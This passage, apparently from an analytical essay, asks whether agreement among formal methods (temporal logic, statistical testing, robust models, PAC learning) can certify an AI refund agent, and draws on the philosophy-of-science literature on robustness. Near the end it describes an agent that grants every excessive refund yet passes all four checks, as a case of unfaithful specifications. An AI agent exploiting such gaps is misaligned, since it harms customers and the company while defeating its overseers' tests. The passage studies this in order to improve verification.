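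Some agreements are mere identities. Wald's test is one particular betting test, for example, so getting the same answer from both adds nothing.

The bounded horizon is the best candidate for a conclusion that different fields reached by different arguments:

- In temporal logic, no algorithm can decide for every formula without a time limit whether some system satisfies it.
- In testing, a session that never ends never earns a pass.
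- In a robust model, a tiny error in one transition probability can move a long-run probability from 0.5 to 1.
- In learning, a PAC guarantee is possible only for finitary properties.

The arguments from testing, robust models and learning all rest on the fact that a finite record can miss a rare event. The undecidability proof doesn't depend on that fact. It encodes a counting machine in a formula, and would hold even if nobody had to estimate a probability. However, it concerns whether any system could meet a requirement, not whether the refund agent does. So the four arguments amount to roughly two, and only the one about rare events bears on certifying the agent.

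Temporal logic also provides an exception, because checking a formula without a time limit is routine when the analyst knows the transition probabilities of a finite chain, as in the earlier calculation for sessions that the customer closes. Checking a given agent requires a horizon because the analyst doesn't know the probabilities.

### When agreement between methods is evidence

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what follows when several methods give the same result. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result the models agree on probably doesn't depend on their simplifications.

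Levins also gave an example in which agreement between models is misleading. Two standard models imply that a species with a higher intrinsic growth rate r has a smaller average population, because a high r in these models also has the unintended effect of speeding up the crash when the population is too large. If the simpler model includes losses to outside predators at a rate m, the population settles at K(1 − m/r), where K is the number the environment can support. With K = 1,000 and m = 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

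Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, sets out William Wimsatt's argument for why agreement between methods should count as evidence. If each of n methods misleads with probability $p_0$, and they fail independently, they all mislead with probability $p_0^n$. Four such methods that each mislead one time in ten would all mislead one time in 10,000. This is the same calculation as for redundant agents, and it also fails if the methods share a cause of error.

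In the company's figures, the session count and the interval model both gave a lower bound of about 0.96, but both used the same six violations. If the judge had missed half of all violations, the corrected bounds would be about 0.94 and 0.93. The two methods would agree almost as closely after the correction as before it, so their agreement is little evidence that the judge caught every violation.

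Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models that share an assumption can't be independent of one another. They also noted that agreement between models doesn't change how well observations support the result. A theorem that follows from five models is no better supported by field data than one that follows from a single model.

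Schupbach accepts that independence is the wrong standard and proposes instead that a new method adds support when it could have ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, the cause might have been something peculiar to that pollen. Grains from other plants moved too, which ruled this out, and powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical and shared most of their possible faults, but each was informative because a rival explanation predicted that the new material would not move.

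Models are a harder case than experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that a fact about the world can't by itself explain why several models imply it. The models must also be able to detect the fact, just as a scale's reading reflects someone's weight only if the scale works. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account fails for the many groups of models whose assumptions about the world contradict one another.

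A more recent objection is that learning a derivation can't confirm anything, because a derivation is a logical truth that an ideal reasoner would already believe with certainty. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real researchers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions. If they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they may reasonably become more confident that it depends on the remaining ones. Lehtinen calls this non-empirical confirmation, and accepts that it supports a claim about the world only through separate evidence for those remaining assumptions. This seems the right way to treat the theorems about horizons, since they are derivations, not observations of agents.

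### Soundness or common form

The strongest case for treating the agreement as evidence of soundness is the horizon, because each argument rules out an explanation that another leaves open. Value iteration can stop too early on formulas without a time limit, but the algorithm can't be the only source of trouble with endless runs, because statistical testing doesn't use it and still can't certify them. Nor does the trouble come just from passively watching whatever customers happen to do, since the learning theorem applies even to a learner that can try any action in any state. Researchers didn't adopt the limit for convenience either. They had built many algorithms for objectives without a horizon, and the theorem showed that none of these could have the guarantee they wanted.

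One shared assumption survives, however. The arguments from testing and learning demand a guarantee that holds whatever the unknown probabilities are. An assessor who is willing to use prior beliefs can do without a horizon. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% belief that the agent can never overpay, perhaps because the payment system seems to block such refunds, and otherwise regards every violation rate per session as equally likely. After 300 clean sessions, the belief that the agent will never overpay rises to

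$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/301} \approx 97\%.$$

An initial belief of 0.1% rises only to 23%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the initial belief, which the assessor has to defend, though inspecting the payment system's code might well justify it. The agreement supports the claim that, without such knowledge of the system, a finite record can certify a requirement only if the requirement has a horizon.

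The opposing argument is that almost any requirement, including a bad one, can be written as a probability bound on a set of runs. The company wanted to exclude the earlier agent that grants every excessive refund, but all four notations accept it. Only 3% of customers ask for such a refund, so the agent satisfies both the PCTL formula and the contract's hard clause. If the company knows only that between 2% and 4% of customers ask, then in the worst case 96% of runs contain no excessive refund, and the robust constraint holds too. The agent passes the test 45% of the time with 300 sessions and almost always with 3,000.

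This second case is stronger when soundness means faithfulness. By Harris's standard, the four methods would need to distinguish a faithful requirement from an unfaithful one, and they can't, because each takes the definition of a breach and the choice of sessions as given. By Schupbach's standard, their agreement rules out no rival explanation, because they would agree just as fully if the requirement missed its purpose. The obliging agent would have to fail any check that could detect the difference. The company could run sessions in which every customer asks for more than the limit, and this agent would commit a breach in every one.
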